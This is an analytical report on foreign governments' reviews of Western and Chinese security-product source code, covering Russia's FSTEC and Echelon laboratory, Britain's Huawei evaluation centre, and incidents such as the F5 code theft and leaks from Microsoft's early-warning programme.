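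A vendor's refusal to allow reviews does not protect code that a foreign laboratory has already read. Symantec released a new version of Endpoint Protection in late 2016 and said that nobody had reviewed the new version's source code, but it kept selling the older version through 2017 and promised updates for it through 2019. Symantec pointed out that it had updated the older version many times since the Russian tests. Those updates may have removed any flaws the laboratory saw in 2012, but they may also have left some in place, because a vendor can deliberately fix only the flaws it knows about.

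### Echelon

Echelon reviewed two of the four products. Its chief executive and majority owner, Alexey Markov, described it to Reuters as a private and independent company that does business with Russia's military and law enforcement. NPO Echelon's *Software and hardware certification* tells prospective clients that the company holds licences from the FSB, the Defence Ministry and FSTEC. Echelon's website mentioned medals the ministry had awarded it in 2013 for the "protection of state secrets" and sometimes called Markov the head of a ministry attestation centre. Markov replied that the medals were generic and that the title meant only that Echelon was a certified outside tester of military technology.

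Echelon is not the only laboratory with such ties. Fortune reported that the Information Security Center, which reviewed IBM's code for FSTEC, began under the auspices of a Defence Ministry institute. Any laboratory that tests products for protecting state secrets will have dealings with the state, so a vendor that insisted on a laboratory without such ties might not have found one.

Echelon must report the flaws it finds to the Russian government. Markov said it does so only after alerting the developer and getting permission to disclose them. FSTEC confirmed that laboratories inform foreign developers before submitting anything to its threat database. The 2018 order does not require the vendor's permission for this reporting. It has FSTEC receive the laboratory's test records in any case, although the vendor should have corrected the product by then.

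Reuters cited the 2014 paper for the statement that Echelon had discovered vulnerabilities in 50% of the software it reviewed. The directors made that claim only about products submitted under FSTEC's newer requirements, and they did not say how many such products there were or how many were foreign. They added that the developers had fixed every flaw.

The 2018 paper gives more detail. In 2016 and 2017 Echelon tested 76 products and found 81 vulnerabilities in 26 of them. Developers took three weeks on average to fix a flaw. Some products contained built-in accounts and master passwords that looked like debugging tools, the kind of backdoor a suspicious government would look for. The directors do not name these products or say where they came from.

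The engineers found most of the 81 flaws by testing guesses about where a product might be weak, not by reading its source code. They based these guesses on the product's documentation and on known flaws in similar products. Foreign developers in most cases had not let Echelon see their source code, so the figures cannot show what the laboratory would have found in it, or whether the code matters less than critics of these reviews suppose. This lack of access also weakens the directors' finding that Russian software had a much larger share of the flaws, a difference they attributed to better development practices abroad.

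Recorded Future looked for signs of misuse in FSTEC's public database of vulnerabilities, which Echelon helps to run. By March 2018 the database contained about 10% of all publicly known flaws, but 61% (30 of 49) of those that Russian state hackers had used in the previous four years. The hackers may have drawn on the database, FSTEC may have been protecting Russian systems from flaws it knew to be in use, or the hackers and FSTEC may both have concentrated on popular software. Recorded Future accepted that the data could not establish a link with the attacks. All 49 flaws had already appeared in the American and Chinese databases, so the comparison has no bearing on flaws that a laboratory might have found and the state kept secret.

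The firm was more confident that FSTEC published the database partly as "legitimate cover" for its reviews of foreign technology. The support for this claim about motive is weak, because the firm reached it mainly by ruling out two other explanations, a shortage of staff and a Chinese-style balance between defence and hacking.

### Critics and defenders

Greg Martin, a former security architect for ArcSight, called the Russian review "a huge security vulnerability". Allen Pomeroy, who had helped ArcSight's customers build their defences, said flaws in the code could stop the software from detecting an attack on the military's network, and that a response would then be "frankly impossible". Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, said he would not have shown the code to anyone. The Pentagon told a senator that reviews by Russia and China might help those countries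 discover vulnerabilities.

Steve Quane of Trend Micro thought it was "incredibly dangerous" to let people look at source code for even a minute, because the best researchers can spot a usable flaw that quickly. Trend Micro sold the US military a product whose code it had refused to show the Russians, so his warning also served the company's commercial interests. Barabanov and colleagues nevertheless name Trend Micro as one of the first two foreign companies to win certificates under FSTEC's newer requirements, though Echelon's later paper shows that a certificate need not involve source code.

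The vendors replied that no code had left their premises, but this did not address Martin's worry about what the reviewers had learned. Alan Paller, founder of the SANS Institute, which trains security analysts, argued more convincingly that an attacker would still have to get past firewalls and other defences before exploiting a flaw in ArcSight. That lowers the risk, but ArcSight is meant to detect intruders who have got past the firewall, so a flaw that stopped it from detecting them would matter most once they were inside.

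Markov said that "everyone is happy" when a laboratory finds a flaw, because the experts have proved their skill and the developer can improve the product. In his experience, decision-makers who knew less about programming were more paranoid. If Echelon reported everything it found, he was largely right, and American customers got safer software at Russian expense, though they would have faced some risk in the weeks before a fix arrived and until they installed it. Inglis assumed that the reviewers would not report everything and Markov said that they did, but neither offered evidence that an outsider could check.

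EFF defended code review in response to the January 2018 story, which it thought made an ordinary request look malicious. A request alone is little evidence of motive. FSTEC went further and told Reuters that its reviews were in line with international practice. Echelon's own directors contradict this. Barabanov and colleagues studied 33 laboratory reports from the American certification scheme and wrote that foreign schemes do not make access to source code mandatory. EFF's argument works better as a criticism of the Pentagon, which relied on ArcSight without asking to read its code, while a Russian laboratory had done so.

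### After the Western vendors left

FSTEC tightened its technical requirements shortly after the Reuters investigations. A presentation by Shevtsov, the head of an FSTEC department, lists new rules on levels of trust and a new method for finding vulnerabilities and undeclared functions, both to be used in tests from June 2019. In August 2021, FSTEC stopped certifying foreign security products whose use Russian law restricts or bans.

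After Russia invaded Ukraine, Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia, and SAP, Intel and Oracle made similar announcements, all by 4 March 2022 (Interfax, 2022). In June, IBM said it was winding down all its business there (IBM, 2022). Under FSTEC's rules, a vendor that stops supporting a product can have its certificate suspended for up to 90 days and then lose it. Many Western vendors' certificates probably ended this way, regardless of what reviewers had thought of the code.

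The Russian government was closing the market at the same time. From 31 March 2022, many state-owned companies needed approval to buy foreign software for critical infrastructure, and they would have to stop using it there from January 2025, according to Tatarstan's state procurement portal's *According to Law No. 223-FZ, it is impossible to purchase foreign software* (2022). The law firm DLA Piper (2022) noted in late April that nobody could get this approval because the government had not yet appointed an agency to give it. Days later, Vladimir Putin banned state bodies and a number of state companies from using data protection software from "unfriendly countries", which included the United States, the United Kingdom and every EU member, as reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin bans Russian state bodies from using data protection software* (2022). According to the Atlantic Council's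 *Russia's Digital Tech Isolationism* (2024), many in the Russian government and technology sector wanted this isolation.

Together, the ban and FSTEC's 2021 rule leave Western security vendors with almost nothing to gain in the state sector from showing their code. The certification scheme continues without them, and in September 2022 FSTEC allowed developers with certified secure-development practices to test changes to their own products. The companies that agreed to reviews in 2015 and 2016 got at most a few more years of sales to the Russian state. The reviewers keep whatever they learned, although it becomes less useful as the vendors change their code.

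### Gaps in the record

The reviews almost certainly took place, since Russian records list them and HPE and McAfee confirmed theirs. The total is much less certain because the counts of 13 and 28 come from FSTEC alone, and Reuters had no comparable figure for the FSB, the agency that the US government accuses of hacking.

The records are also easy to misread. FSTEC's rules require an outside laboratory for every new product certificate. Recorded Future concluded that FSTEC does not use outside companies for its reviews, but it based this on a notice that FSTEC did not deal with intermediaries over licences, which permit a company to do a certain kind of work rather than certify a product. American procurement records can show that an agency bought HANA or ArcSight, but the agency may have been running a different version from the one the Russians read.

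None of these records gives the findings of a review. FSTEC's certificate form has spaces for the product, its developer, the requirements it met, the laboratory and the dates of the reports, but none for flaws. Interviews did not supply the findings either. The US officials had suspicions but no specific cases, and Echelon cited a non-disclosure agreement when Reuters asked about HPE. FSTEC could probably use the test records it receives to list each foreign product's flaws and when the vendor fixed them, but the list would omit any flaw that a reviewer noticed and did not write down.

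## What a published inspection found: Huawei in the United Kingdom

From 2015 to 2021, Britain published annual reports on what inspectors had found in products made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Unlike the Russian records, the reports include descriptions of flaws, counts of bad code and details of Huawei's response. They cover one vendor in one country, but they are the best public evidence of what source-code review can achieve when the host government trusts the reviewers and the work continues for a decade.

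### A laboratory inside the company

Huawei came to prominence in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. It went on to supply Vodafone, EE, O2, TalkTalk, Virgin Media and Sky. In 2010 the company and the government agreed on a way to manage the risk, and that November Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) describes the arrangement. Huawei owned and fully funded the centre, but the staff had to be British nationals who could pass Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services need. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored their clearances. Andy Hopkins, who ran the centre until 2015, had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

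The Oversight Board began work in early 2014, after a parliamentary committee called for an urgent review of the centre in 2013 and the review recommended closer supervision. The Board had a chairman from GCHQ, a Huawei executive as his deputy, and members from government departments, BT and Vodafone. GCHQ made the final decision if members disagreed. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, later took over the agency's role. All Board members, including those from Huawei, agreed to even the most critical reports.

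Huawei paid the inspectors, which gave them a reason to be lenient, so the government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check each year whether Huawei's headquarters could interfere with their work. The first audit found that Huawei's British management had been setting the inspectors' bonuses without consulting the centre's managers, who then gained the right to review the bonuses. The auditors never found a major concern, but they did not assess the technical work. The centre's later reports are better evidence of its independence, because a centre under Huawei's control is unlikely to have produced them.

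The arrangement also gave a foreign spy agency, GCHQ, early knowledge of flaws in equipment that Huawei might be selling elsewhere. From 2012 the centre normally sent its findings to the British authorities, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was nationally significant, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei while British operators protected themselves, and it did so in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei accepted much the same risk that American critics saw in the Russian reviews. Outsiders cannot tell whether GCHQ ever used one of these flaws abroad before Huawei fixed it.

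### Seven years of verdicts

The centre's work consisted of product evaluations, which tested one product in isolation, and solution evaluations, which tested several products together in an imitation of an operator's network.

| Year of work | Staff | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | The Board's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25 | 5 | 4 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2015 | 30 | 10 | 4 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
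| 2017 | Not given | 27 | 3 | "Limited assurance" |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 3 | "Limited assurance" |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 4 | "Limited assurance" |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | 5 | "No overall improvement" in quality |

In its report on 2016, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the Board again found the risks sufficiently mitigated. Evaluations fell in 2020 mainly because of the pandemic, as the inspectors could do their core work only inside the secure building. The Board did not give an overall cost, but it reported that the centre's 2018 budget was 160% of the previous year's, partly because of a move to new premises.

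The Board also did not publish exact totals of vulnerabilities. In 2015, three of the centre's discoveries required intervention in live networks, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016). The centre reported "several hundred" vulnerabilities and issues to operators in 2018, and it reported significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed that increase to better inspection and to a few very badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products were getting worse.

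Most of the flaws were familiar ones, such as default passwords, weak encryption and programming errors that let an outsider crash a device. Many were serious, and some remained in new versions of a product after the centre had reported them in older ones.

### Matching the code to the product

Inspectors who have read the source code still have to show that the customer's equipment runs it. The British reports give the fullest account of how hard this can be. Kaspersky's centres let visitors test whether the code matches the product, and AI models raise a similar problem.

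Take the five-line program from the CEPR primer, which tells users aged 18 or more that they can vote. To establish binary equivalence, an inspector would:

1. obtain the source code and a list of the exact tools the vendor used to build the program
2. build the program from that code on a separate machine
3. calculate a digital fingerprint, or checksum, for the new binary and for the one the vendor ships
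4. compare the two fingerprints and, if they differ, find and explain every difference between the files

If the fingerprints match, the files are almost certainly identical. But they often fail to match even when nobody has tampered with the code. Some build tools write the time into the file, so two builds a minute apart will differ. Another compiler might turn the test "18 or more" into "more than 17", which gives the same answer for whole numbers but produces different bytes. Or the build might pick up an old, undocumented message-display component from the vendor's machine without anyone noticing, in which case the product contains code that the inspector has never read. A mismatch shows only that the files differ, so the inspector can't tell from it whether the cause is a timestamp or a backdoor.

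The usual remedy is a reproducible build, which keeps the clock setting, the tools and the contents of the build machine constant so that the same code always produces the same file. The Board asked for slightly less, a binary equivalent to Huawei's official release but not necessarily identical to it, so the inspectors could accept differences they understood.

Huawei's build process made even that difficult. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes build machines cluttered with source code and the remains of earlier builds. The same tools appeared several times on one machine, and many were long out of support. Some compilers could produce different results from the same code, or optimised it differently depending on the machine's settings.

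The centre first tried to match code to products in 2011 and failed, because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the code, extracted for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide all the code. It finished resending the code in 2017, ahead of schedule, and the inspectors found that all the new packages contained more code than the old ones, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018).

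The centre had therefore worked from incomplete code for about six years, although the government's 2013 review had called it the best way to ensure "continued complete access" to Huawei's products, code and engineers. The Board did not accuse Huawei of deliberately hiding anything, and a company might, to save effort, send only the code for the features its customers had bought. But the favourable verdicts of the first three reports deserve less weight than they appeared to at the time, because nobody could then show that the inspectors had read the code running in British networks.

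By early 2018 Huawei and the centre had managed a repeatable build of one of four pilot products, a piece of broadband equipment. British operators could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked. At the end of the year the inspectors had still not validated the other three products. In 2019 they verified binary equivalence for eight product builds, eight years after the first attempt, and Huawei promised it for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) also gives a figure of eight builds for 2020, but does not make clear whether these were new. The NCSC doubted that the success would last, because Huawei was treating each match as a special project for Britain rather than a normal result of its build process.

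While the problem was unsolved, The Strategist, an Australian policy site, argued that much of the centre's testing might be irrelevant to the products in use. It was right about the source-code review, but the inspectors also examined binaries and tested products in imitations of real networks, neither of which depended on having the right source code.

### Seventy copies of OpenSSL

In 2018 the centre compared two major versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network by radio. Huawei meant the later version to include all its recent improvements.

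The inspectors looked at OpenSSL, a widely used open-source library that encrypts connections. The earlier version of the base-station software contained 70 full copies of it, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies from 14 releases. When someone discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei has to find and fix every affected copy, and with so many it could easily miss one. The later version had only six full copies, from two releases, and 17 partial copies from three. But it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006, which an attacker could have learned about without access to Huawei's source code.

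The centre also counted unsafe memory functions in the binary for one circuit board that handles traffic from untrusted sources. In the C programming language, `memcpy` copies data from one place in memory to another without checking whether it fits. If attackers control the length of the data, they may be able to overwrite what lies next to it and take over the program. Safer versions of the function also take the size of the destination and refuse to write past it. Huawei's own coding rules, mandatory since 2013, required safe handling of memory. The inspectors found:

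| Type of function | Safe calls | Unsafe calls | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocks of memory (`memcpy` and similar) | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
| Copying text (`strcpy` and similar) | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| Formatting text (`sprintf` and similar) | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

These are calls to risky functions, and not every one is a vulnerability, because a programmer may have checked the size elsewhere. A more troubling discovery was this line in the source code:

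`#define SAFE_LIBRARY_memcpy(dest, destMax, src, count) memcpy(dest, src, count)`

It makes the compiler replace every call to a "safe" function with the unsafe one and discard `destMax`, the size of the destination. A reviewer who read only the calls would think the programmers had followed the rules. The Oversight Board reported that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". They were probably trying to satisfy Huawei's own checks, since the inspectors also found that someone had inappropriately switched off warnings from code-checking tools. Having both the source and the binary was valuable here because the binary showed that the unsafe functions were in the product, and the source showed one way they had got there.

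Another problem was that many Huawei products used an old operating system bought from an outside supplier. Mainstream support for it would end in 2020, but Huawei planned to keep the products in service for longer. All programs on that system shared one area of memory, so an attacker who broke into one could reach the rest. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards. In 2020 they dealt with another 35%, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% still to fix.

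Huawei was better at fixing individual flaws than at changing how it wrote software. GCHQ's experts first demanded proper control over code and build tools in 2010. When the centre described many of the remaining faults in 2016, Huawei rejected the findings. In 2018 the company accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the NCSC found its plan for the 4G base station unacceptable and saw no credible plan for any other product. During 2020 Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, yet the Board saw no overall improvement in quality. The roughly 40 inspectors in Oxfordshire had real influence over the equipment in British networks but much less over Huawei itself, which had 170,000 employees in 2015.

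### Limited assurance and the question of intent

When the Board gave "limited assurance", it meant it could only partly vouch for Britain's ability to manage the risks from Huawei's equipment in the long term. It was not reporting an attack on the networks, and in its 2020 report it said they were no more vulnerable than the year before.

The Board's reasons for withholding full assurance changed. In 2018 its main difficulty was that it could not trace the code the inspectors read to the binaries the operators used. In 2019 it also cited the software's poor quality and the lack of a credible plan to improve it. The eight successful matches that year did not restore full assurance, because binary equivalence proves that the inspectors read the right code but does not show that the code is good.

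The NCSC could give even limited assurance only because the centre's work had produced a fairly good understanding of the defects in the existing equipment. In an emergency, the NCSC could tell Huawei how to repair the equipment, as it did once in 2019. But it expected new products to be harder to manage because the inspectors would know less about them.

The NCSC said in both 2019 and 2020 that it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects, which it attributed to poor engineering and poor security habits. This judgement is credible because the agency had eight or nine years of inspections to draw on and no obvious interest in protecting Huawei, but it applies only to the defects the inspectors found.

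The inspectors might have missed a well-hidden backdoor or taken it for one more mistake. In 2019, for example, the centre discovered critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line equipment that an attacker could reach from the user's side of the network, and operators had to take what the Board called extraordinary action. Huawei patched the flaws but added a command that switched off the product's other protective checks. The NCSC blamed careless repair work, and nothing in the public record contradicts it, but a suspicious reader might have taken the command for a backdoor.

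The NCSC warned that a range of attackers could exploit the vulnerabilities, so the Chinese state would not have needed to plant anything. The agency knew of nobody who had exploited them in Britain, and the protections around most operators' networks made an attack harder.

### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020, after two very critical reports, the government still allowed operators to use Huawei's equipment within limits. The NCSC (2020) published its advice on high-risk vendors on 28 January, and the new framework relied partly on the centre's continued inspections. The government could have excluded Huawei then if poor engineering alone had been enough reason to do so.

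In May the United States tightened its sanctions, restricting Huawei's ability to have the chips it designed made anywhere in the world with American technology or software. On 14 July Oliver Dowden, the culture secretary, told Parliament that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of the year and, by 2027, remove what they had already installed. The National Security Council had made the decision in a meeting chaired by the prime minister, Boris Johnson, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Dowden expected the decision to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to $2.5 billion, Fortune (2020) reported.

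The NCSC wrote that the American rule had led it to change its advice and had increased the risk to British networks. Without its usual chips, Huawei would have to redesign its products around substitutes, and the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some of those products. In late 2019 the inspectors had already begun examining products in which Huawei had replaced American components. They concluded that they would need to do much more work on hardware, which might limit how many products they could cover. The concern was reasonable, because they had needed eight years to match eight builds under the old conditions.

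Politics mattered too. Fortune described the ban as the government giving in to pressure from the United States and from many MPs in the ruling Conservative Party. The technical and political explanations are hard to separate, because American policy had created the technical problem. The government may also have welcomed a technical reason to do what its allies wanted.

The Oversight Board had no input into the decisions of 2020. After the July announcement, however, the UK government cited the Board's 2018, 2019 and 2020 reports in a legal document, the *Huawei Draft Designation Notice*, as evidence that Huawei's engineering was poor and its processes opaque. The notice added that the sanctions had made these concerns worse. The inspections were therefore part of the case against Huawei, but the timing suggests that they did not trigger the ban.

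Ed Brewster, a spokesperson for Huawei's British company, called the ban "bad news for anyone in the UK with a mobile phone" and warned of higher bills and a deeper digital divide, according to Telecoms Tech News (2020). Before the ban, a company representative had asked for time to work around the new sanctions, telling Verdict that Huawei had coped with the previous ones without interrupting supply. Huawei had also offered to set aside enough stockpiled equipment and spares to meet two British operators' expected needs for five years, according to the NCSC analysis quoted in *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*.

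That last offer was the most relevant to the inspectors' problem, because stockpiled equipment would presumably contain components they already knew. But it covered only two operators and would have left Britain dependent on a supplier whose later products the centre might not be able to assess.

The sanctions also disrupted the centre. It belonged to Huawei's British company, so when the United States blacklisted that company in 2019, the inspectors had trouble obtaining some of their testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a separate Huawei-owned company that was not on the American list. The Oversight Board expected operators to submit far fewer new products after the ban.

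### What Huawei gained and lost

The centre helped Huawei keep selling in Britain for a decade. The inspectors found flaws that Huawei's own engineers had missed and helped fix them, which presumably benefited customers elsewhere who used the same code. A Western intelligence agency also stated that the defects in Huawei's products did not appear to be the work of the Chinese government. Kaspersky never obtained a similar statement from Washington.

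In return, Huawei had its failings made public. When the 2018 report appeared, a spokesman told ISPreview (*Gov Report Warns UK Telecoms May Face Security Risk from Huawei*, 2018) that Huawei was grateful for the feedback and committed to addressing the issues. The next report was more critical. The law firm Skadden (2019) called it the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security by any national government, and noted that it supported American officials' concerns with technical detail. Readers could easily overlook the finding about Chinese interference and remember the 70 copies of OpenSSL.

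Huawei's competitors faced no published inspection of this kind. The NCSC measured Huawei against what it considered good industry practice, so its reports show that Huawei's software fell short of that standard, but not that it was worse than competitors' software.

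## Whether access to code has led to attacks: the record of incidents

By January 2018, Reuters had published three investigations of Russian source-code reviews and had found no cyberattack in which a review played a part. The American officials it interviewed could not name one either. According to Fortune, they had been warning companies about the risk, so they had good reason to give any example they had. Symantec, which had pulled out of the reviews, said it did not believe Russia had tried to hack into its products.

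The officials may, however, have known of cases they could not discuss. The records Reuters used can show who bought a reviewed product, but not how anyone later broke into it. Reuters' findings concern Russia and stop in January 2018, so they are not evidence about later attacks or about reviews in China.

Some security experts told Reuters that hackers were more likely to get into networks in other ways than through source-code reviews. If so, attacks that began with a review would be rare even if Russian laboratories passed on everything they saw.

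### How little silence proves

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30% chance (an invented figure) that a source-code review has led to an attack, then learns that nobody has publicly traced an attack to a review. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely it is that such an attack and its cause would have become public.

In 300 of 1,000 hypothetical histories, a review led to an attack, and in the other 700 it did not. If no such attack is publicly known, a person can rule out the histories in which the public found out about one, and has to judge from the rest.

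| Chance that the public learns of the attack and its cause | Silent histories with an attack | Silent histories without one | Chance of an attack, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 270 | 700 | 270 / 970, or about 28% |
| 8 in 10 | 60 | 700 | 60 / 760, or about 8% |

If p is the initial probability that access to code led to an attack, and t is the probability that such an attack would be publicly traced to that access, then the probability after no reports is p(1 − t) / (1 − pt). This is close to p when t is low and much smaller than p when t is high.

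To trace an attack to a code review, investigators would have to work out who the attackers were, which flaw they used and where they learned of it. The attacked computer may help with the first two questions, but it doesn't record who inspected the source code in a clean room. Answering the third would probably take a defector, a leaked document or an intelligence service willing to publish what it knew. So t is likely to be low, and some better-documented cases, in which outsiders got hold of code or details of flaws by other routes, help to show how low.

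### The SolarWinds intruders at Microsoft

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, an American maker of network-management software, and used it to enter customers' networks. At Microsoft, one of those customers, they viewed source code for small subsets of the components of Azure (its cloud service), Intune (which manages companies' devices) and Exchange (its email server), according to Redmondmag's *Solorigate Attackers Saw Microsoft Code* (2021). Microsoft said that the intruders were searching the code for secrets, such as passwords and keys, but that the code contained none. The company found no indication that anyone had used its systems to attack others.

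Microsoft also said that its security did not depend on keeping its source code secret. This is hard to reconcile with its executive Jim Allchin's 2002 testimony that disclosure could damage national security. Microsoft had an obvious reason to play down the danger, since intruders had just seen its code. But a company that lets dozens of governments read its code can only sensibly assume that its security does not depend on secrecy.

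Microsoft's findings do not rule out that the intruders noticed a flaw and remembered it. About two weeks after the company gave these details, it released urgent fixes for Exchange, which hackers were attacking around the world. Microsoft blamed a Chinese espionage group called Hafnium and looked for a leak among its own security partners, although the timing alone might have suggested the people who had just been reading Exchange's code.

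The intruders had the advantage over official reviewers of working unwatched. But they saw only small parts of each product and could not question the vendor's engineers. An accredited laboratory that spends weeks on one product with the vendor's help could easily learn more about it.

### The theft from F5

F5 is an American company whose BIG-IP products direct network traffic and control who may connect, often for government agencies and very large companies. On 9 August 2025 it detected intruders in its systems. In October it told investors that the intruders had had long-term access and had stolen part of BIG-IP's source code and information about vulnerabilities that F5 had not yet disclosed, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025). F5 blamed an unnamed state. The security news site teiss reported that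 two people briefed on the investigation had told Reuters the hackers worked for China.

The stolen information about vulnerabilities was probably more dangerous than the stolen source code. *Threat Brief*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that attackers who steal source code still need time to find a usable flaw in it, but these attackers also had a list of flaws that F5 had already found. F5 disclosed 45 vulnerabilities that quarter, up from six the quarter before.

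The American government issued an emergency directive, quoted by FedRAMP (2025), the federal programme that approves cloud services. The directive warned that the stolen code could give the thieves "a technical advantage", because they could study it, by reading it and by running the program, to find flaws nobody else knew about and build attacks on them. It called this an "imminent threat" to federal networks. Much the same reasoning applies to a foreign government that lawfully obtains a full copy of a product's code.

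A week after the announcement, F5's *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025) reported no evidence that anyone was exploiting the stolen information, and two outside firms had confirmed that nobody had tampered with the company's code. Customers had downloaded the corrected software 24,000 times.

The evidence became less clear in March 2026, when F5 learned that attackers were using one of the flaws it had published on the day it announced the theft, and that the flaw was much more serious than it had thought. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) notes that F5 did not say when the attacks had begun. They may have started before October, when only F5 and the thieves are likely to have known about the flaw, or afterwards, when anyone could compare the old software with the corrected version to see what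 F5 had changed. The October fix worked, so customers who installed it quickly may have escaped the attacks.

In September 2026, F5 fixed another critical flaw that attackers were already exploiting (Constantin, 2026, *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM*). The thieves could have found it in the stolen code, but hackers also find flaws in widely used products without the source, so the timing is only weak evidence that they did.

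F5 knew about the theft, roughly what the thieves had taken and which flaws attackers later used, but the published accounts do not establish whether either attack used the stolen material. A vendor that has hosted a review knows much less, because it cannot tell what the reviewers noticed. It may also prefer not to raise the subject, because disclosure can hurt business. F5 told investors to expect some disruption to sales, and its shares fell 5.8% in after-hours trading.

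The thieves were in F5's network for at least 12 months, according to Help Net Security, and they took files away, which a supervised review in a clean room prevents. The theft is closer to a case in which a vendor gives a government its own copy of the code, although that vendor at least knows who has it. The theft also shows why vendors that open their development records as well as their code, as Kaspersky does with some of its security-testing documents, need to make sure those records do not list flaws they have yet to fix.

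### Leaks from Microsoft's early-warning programme

Since 2008, Microsoft's Active Protections Program has told security companies about unfixed flaws shortly before the public hears of them, so that antivirus and firewall makers can protect their customers sooner. The members include at least a dozen Chinese companies, which used to receive the details at least 24 hours before Microsoft released a fix, according to Claims Journal. Some of them also received "proof of concept" code, which shows how an attack on the flaw would work.

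In March 2012, proof-of-concept code for a critical Windows flaw appeared on a Chinese-language forum. eWeek reported that Microsoft investigated and identified Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese network-security company in the programme, as the source. Microsoft accused the company of breaking the non-disclosure agreement it had signed.

The Exchange attacks of 2021 raised the same suspicion. Microsoft had told its top tier of members about a critical flaw around 18 February and released the fix on 2 March. TechCentral, citing people familiar with the investigation, reported that Microsoft's inquiry focused on at least two Chinese companies.

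In July 2025 hackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. The victims included the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers for at least some of the attacks, and Beijing denied involvement. Microsoft had warned members of its early-warning programme about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and saw the first attempts to exploit them on 7 July. According to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, this timing led some experts to think a rogue member was the most likely explanation.

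Microsoft said only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause". ProPublica found that engineers based in China had maintained SharePoint for years, and saw screenshots of them fixing bugs in the version the hackers attacked, which suggests one alternative explanation. Microsoft said that an engineer in the United States supervised the team. Another possibility is that the hackers found the flaws themselves. Microsoft also lets governments in its source-code programme read part of SharePoint's code, and China was an early member, but neither Satter nor Claims Journal links the attacks to that programme.

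The same month, Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. These members now get a general written description when Microsoft releases the fix, so the programme no longer gives them early warning. The change presumably slows protection for the customers of Chinese security firms, most of whom had nothing to do with any leak. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, nevertheless called it "fantastic", because Chinese members have to respond to their government's incentives.

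These leaks resemble the main danger of a source-code review more closely than the F5 theft does. In both the programme and a review, a vendor gives outsiders access under a signed agreement and has to trust them with knowledge of a flaw. Microsoft told the programme's members where the flaw was, while a reviewer has to find one. But the members' advantage lasted only days or weeks, until the fix came out. A reviewer who finds a flaw and keeps quiet can use it until someone else discovers it, which may take years.

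The three episodes also suggest that leaks are hard to trace publicly. Microsoft knew exactly which flaws it had disclosed, to whom and when, far more than a vendor knows after a review. Yet it publicly identified a culprit only in 2012, when the leaked code itself appeared on a forum. Three episodes are too few to yield a percentage, and in 2021 and 2025 there may have been no leak to trace. But if tracing is this hard even with Microsoft's knowledge, the chance of publicly tracing an attack to a review is probably closer to one in ten than to eight in ten. The absence of a known attack should then hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger, and people who thought the reviews harmless in 2017 need other reasons to keep thinking so.

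### China's 48-hour rule

One such reason is that a state may have easier ways to learn about flaws. In July 2021 three Chinese agencies issued rules on security vulnerabilities, which took effect that September. *Sleight of hand*, an Atlantic Council study (Cary and Del Rosso 2023), explains that any company doing business in China must report a flaw in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. The rules also forbid researchers to publish code that demonstrates an attack, or to describe a flaw before a fix is available unless they coordinate with the vendor and the ministry.

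Asking researchers to wait for a fix is ordinary good practice. The two-day deadline for telling the state is contentious because few companies can fix a flaw that quickly. Developers took an average of three weeks to fix the flaws that Echelon found in Moscow. The Chinese ministry will therefore usually learn of a flaw while customers are still exposed to it.

The ministry must then share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national centre for responding to computer emergencies. The centre runs its own database, which it opens to partner organisations. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. Organisations that break into computers can therefore obtain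 the reports, though this does not prove that they use them.

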